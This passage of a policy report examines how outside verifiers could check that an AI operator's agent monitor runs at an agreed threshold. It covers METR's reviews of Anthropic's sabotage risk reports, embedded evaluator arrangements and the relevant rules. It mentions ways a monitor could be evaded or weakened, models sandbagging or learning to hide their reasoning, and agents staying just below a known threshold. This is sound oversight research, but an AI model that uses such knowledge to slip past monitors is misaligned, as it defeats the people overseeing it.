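A verifier needs no secret key to check an attestation, but if it also signs changes to the settings, it must keep its signing key off the operator's machines. An operator with a copy of that key could approve its own changes.

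The test accounts also need protection from suspension. If the operator may suspend them at will, it can end a series of tests that is producing unfavorable results, just as U.S. Bank stopped testing below its thresholds.

### Who could hold this access

A regulator does not depend on the operator for income and may have the power to demand answers, but it needs staff who know where to look. The OCC had U.S. Bank's alert targets for years before a former bank employee on its staff spotted the problem.

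A customer can easily check the agents that work on its own servers, because it already has the access records and the check doesn't expose anyone else's data. But this check doesn't cover the operator's internal agents, which may have the most dangerous access.

A paid auditor could cover both. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of an AI model from audits of the systems around it, such as logging, access control and monitoring. They rate the cost of system audits as medium, because ordinary IT and security auditors have most of the skills needed. Audits of a model or classifier cost more, need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. An ordinary audit firm could therefore check the log and the configuration in the running example, but would probably need specialists to write convincing test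 actions.

Annual audits would be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so an operator that adopts each new one could change its agents' model three times between audits. The operator would also usually pay the auditor, which creates pressure to overlook problems. A multi-year contract that the operator cannot end because of a bad result would reduce that pressure.

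An embedded evaluator works in the operator's offices and on its equipment, so they can read transcripts without taking them off-site and ask engineers about traffic that no document mentions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement, citing as one use checking whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Embedding takes a lot of staff time. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI involves six people for four months, although it covers much more than a single monitor threshold.

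*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, notes that few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. It also notes that reviewing an evaluation's design cannot catch errors that arise only when the tests run. Similarly, an auditor who reads an operator's monitoring policy can judge whether it is sound, but cannot tell from it which threshold the software actually applied.

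In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. According to *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, these reviews can improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but they add costs, create security risks and can damage the company's reputation. Practices from other industries can reduce these problems.

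Several verifiers can share the access. In the running example, a regulator and two customers could each receive the tree heads, and the customers could also compare the log with their own access records. An auditor could hold the full log and send the test actions. Only a few approved people would read transcripts, on the operator's premises. Gomez and colleagues list similar precautions, including tiers of access, a secure "clean room" and limits on how long and how fast an auditor may read. Dividing the work limits what any one verifier can leak, and an operator would need the cooperation of several parties to hide a breach. But someone must still be responsible for combining the results, or each party may assume that another has checked what it has not.

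### What METR checked and what Anthropic told it

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed published examples of outside review. They cover the overall risk from Anthropic's models rather than compliance with a threshold, but they show how much a reviewer can establish independently.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and other private material. METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of the assumptions its assessment depended on, and asked the company to confirm each one and explain its answer. METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers so that they could object to any that were wrong.

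METR then sought to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the checklist. One interview is a weak check on answers about training, testing and monitoring, because few people at a large company know all three areas equally well.

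One item on the checklist was for Anthropic to confirm that it had run monitoring that should have detected a model deliberately underperforming in tests. No item covered which threshold the monitors used or what share of traffic they covered. METR did ask for evidence of the monitors' accuracy, and Anthropic supplied some. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of agent transcripts, but decided against it because the behaviours in that collection did not match those the monitors were meant to detect. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's evidence to judge the monitors' accuracy.

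| Matter | How METR knew |
|---|---|
| Whether the public report marked all its redactions | Compared both versions |
| How long a task the models could complete | Had made its own estimates earlier |
| Checklist answers | Anthropic's word, plus one interview |
| Accuracy of the monitors | Evidence from Anthropic |
| Growth in computing power between models | Anthropic's estimate, which METR could not verify directly |
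| No relevant whistleblower reports | Anthropic's word |

Anthropic corrected one of its answers after METR asked for details. It had first said that training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When Anthropic looked further, it found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, and an operator could make a similar honest mistake about a threshold. For example, an engineer who reads 0.70 in the configuration file may confirm in good faith that the agreed setting is in force, without knowing that another team's software subtracts 0.10 from every score.

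Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. METR concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but disagreed with parts of the argument. It also recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on incidents people had identified and on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

In March 2026, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared the unredacted text, along with other materials. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the report and then the 3 March version. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected that there could be more. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already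 been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use provides good evidence about a model's behaviour, but it would not reveal the threshold on a company's internal monitor.

In May, METR (2026) again used private material to review one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the risk from AI that automates research. The monitoring gap on the human-feedback platforms concerned a different risk, biological weapons. A reviewer given only one section has no particular reason to ask about traffic missing from another.

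According to METR's *Updates*, METR staff have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI to stress-test the companies' monitoring of their own agents, joined at OpenAI by a colleague from the research organisation Redwood Research.

### What the embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The terms they have since announced differ considerably.

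Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work at the company. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Under the terms reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

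With this access, METR could plausibly inspect a monitor's settings and logs for Anthropic's internal agents. But the access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture, so a verifier under the same terms could not rerun a monitor on customers' transcripts. If the monitor were a probe that reads a model's internal states, the verifier might not have what it needs to rerun the probe at all. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough.

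Other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. That tier would not suit a verifier, because an operator would have little to fear from failing a threshold check if it could block publication of the result.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. For a verifier, the most important difference is that regulators appoint bank examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. CNA reports that experts see this as a threat to independence.

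OpenAI announced its first arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering access to monitoring systems, source code and the staff responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitors. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

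Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for a six-week pilot and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under such a restriction, a verifier that found the wrong threshold on agents running an internal model could not tell the public, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report.

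Apollo's evaluators can publish what OpenAI employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who have not been approved in advance. The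 objection matters somewhat for a threshold check, because a verifier with a full log can find an unreviewed flag without talking to anyone, but may need an engineer to mention a group of agents that is never logged.

A narrow scope could also suit a threshold check if the parties choose it well. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. The claim "Every agent action that scored 0.70 or more reached a reviewer within 24 hours" is unusually easy to test this way.

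### Whether the rules reach a monitor setting

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six American technology companies signed in September 2026, has the wording closest to this subject. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

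The words "as intended" leave a large gap because the company decides what is intended. If an operator deliberately raises its threshold to 0.80, a monitor running at 0.80 is operating as intended. An auditor could find a breach only if the operator had also committed to 0.70. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The Accord therefore permits threshold checks but gives no outsider the right to carry one out.

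Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code. If a provider relied on a monitor to control a serious risk from its model, the Commission could probably ask for the monitor's configuration and records. But it would be checking compliance with the Act, not with a private agreement, and these articles don't give customers or auditors their own access. They also don't cover a company that only runs agents on someone else's model.

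The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, deals mainly with internal oversight. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, Commitment 8 requires a company to assign someone to assess how it manages systemic risks, including its monitoring and controls, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company decides whether an outsider does this work. A board could use the commitment to have someone check that the agreed threshold is in use, but an outside verifier could not rely on it to get access.

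In the United States, audits under Illinois SB 315 start only in 2028. How useful they are for a threshold agreement will depend on the standard the auditors use. For example, an audit of whether a company follows its published safety framework would cover the threshold only if the framework stated it. The parties could solve this by adding the threshold, or a commitment to it, to the framework.

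Two California proposals address who may act as an assessor. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have state-approved private organisations certify AI developers. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Both could help the parties find a credible verifier, but the verifier would still need a contract to get a copy of the log or to send test actions.

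No public agreement appears to name a monitor threshold set by an outside party. Neither the Accord nor the terms that Transluce published contains one. A private contract could include one, and companies would have reason to keep it secret, since a published threshold might help an agent or an attacker stay just below it. For now, a verifier that wants to check a threshold has to negotiate nearly all of its rights in the agreement.

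### When the setting does not match

The agreement should specify what happens after a failed check, because the parties will find it hard to agree once one of them has been accused. Existing pilots offer only a partial model. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's safety committee, or directly to the committee if that is not enough. That procedure covers disputes about the terms of the work but not what to do when a safeguard turns out to be wrong.

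The first step is to decide what counts as a mismatch. A score of 0.70 or more without a timely review counts as one, but a bad series of tests or a few reruns outside the tolerance only justify a closer look.

When a check finds a mismatch, the operator should record the current settings and program versions, then immediately restore the agreed threshold, before discussing the cause. In the running example, a threshold of 0.80 means that 125 actions an hour miss the review they should have had, so a four-hour deadline for restoring the threshold would limit the additional backlog to 500 actions. The operator could have a week to explain the cause, since a rushed explanation is more likely to be wrong.

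Whether a wrong setting counts as a fault or a breach should depend on what the operator does, because its intentions are hard to prove. The parties could treat it as a fault if the records are complete and the operator reports it promptly and corrects it in time. Missing records, false scores or a late correction would make it a breach. If a deployment script restored an old default, that would usually be a fault. If the same thing happened three times in a year, the agreement could count the third as a breach, because by then the operator should have fixed the script.

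The verifier also needs to know when the problem began. If the operator only raised the threshold, the log shows the date. If it lowered the scores before logging them, the verifier can rerun the monitor on old records. Suppose the operator subtracted 0.10 from all scores between 0.70 and 0.80, starting at some unknown point in the last 180 days. The verifier first tests a day in the middle of that period. If it finds false scores, it next tests the middle of the first half, and otherwise the middle of the second. Eight such tests identify the day the change began. If each test reruns the monitor on 20 records with logged scores just below 0.70, the search takes 160 reruns and costs about $2. This works only if the operator made the change once and kept it.

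The operator must then deal with the actions it missed, and the cost of doing so depends heavily on what went wrong. The table assumes that the problem lasted 30 days.

| What went wrong | What the operator must do | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.80, scores genuine | Review the actions that scored from 0.70 to 0.80 | 90,000 actions, 4,500 hours |
| A tenth of traffic unscored | Score that traffic, then review the new flags | 3 million actions, $36,000 for scoring |
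| Wrong monitor on all traffic | Score everything again, then review the new flags | 30 million actions, $360,000 for scoring |

In the first case, reviewers would on average find up to 90 harmful actions, but the work would take the entire review staff 18 days. They could start with the agents that have the widest access. The operator should use the agreed version of the monitor for this, so it must keep that version for as long as it keeps the transcripts. It can also run a newer monitor.

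The review should go back to the day the problem started. U.S. Bank's reanalysis covered only the six months before each repair, although some of its limits had been in place for years. Anthropic's gap on the human-feedback platforms lasted eleven months, so an operator that deleted transcripts after six months could not have examined the first five months of the gap.

Most changes to the monitor will be improvements, so the agreement needs a quick way to approve them. Suppose the operator wants to switch to a new monitor that catches 90% of the reference set at a threshold of 0.62. For a week, it runs both monitors on all traffic and flags an action if either monitor reaches its threshold. If each monitor flags 5,000 actions a day and 4,000 of those are flagged by both, reviewers get 6,000 flags a day, which adds 50 hours of work. The verifier reads a sample of the actions that only one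 monitor flagged and repeats the reference test. If the verifier approves the change, both parties sign the new version and threshold, and the log records when the change took effect.

Each log record identifies the monitor that produced its score, so the verifier can apply the 0.70 threshold to records from the old monitor and 0.62 to those from the new one. If the operator switches before getting approval, the new records fail the check, even if the new monitor is better. The operator can then go back to the old monitor and use it to score the traffic it missed, or keep the new one under the rule for emergency changes and accept a review afterwards. A verifier that takes months over each approval will push the operator toward emergency changes, so the agreement should give the verifier a deadline too.
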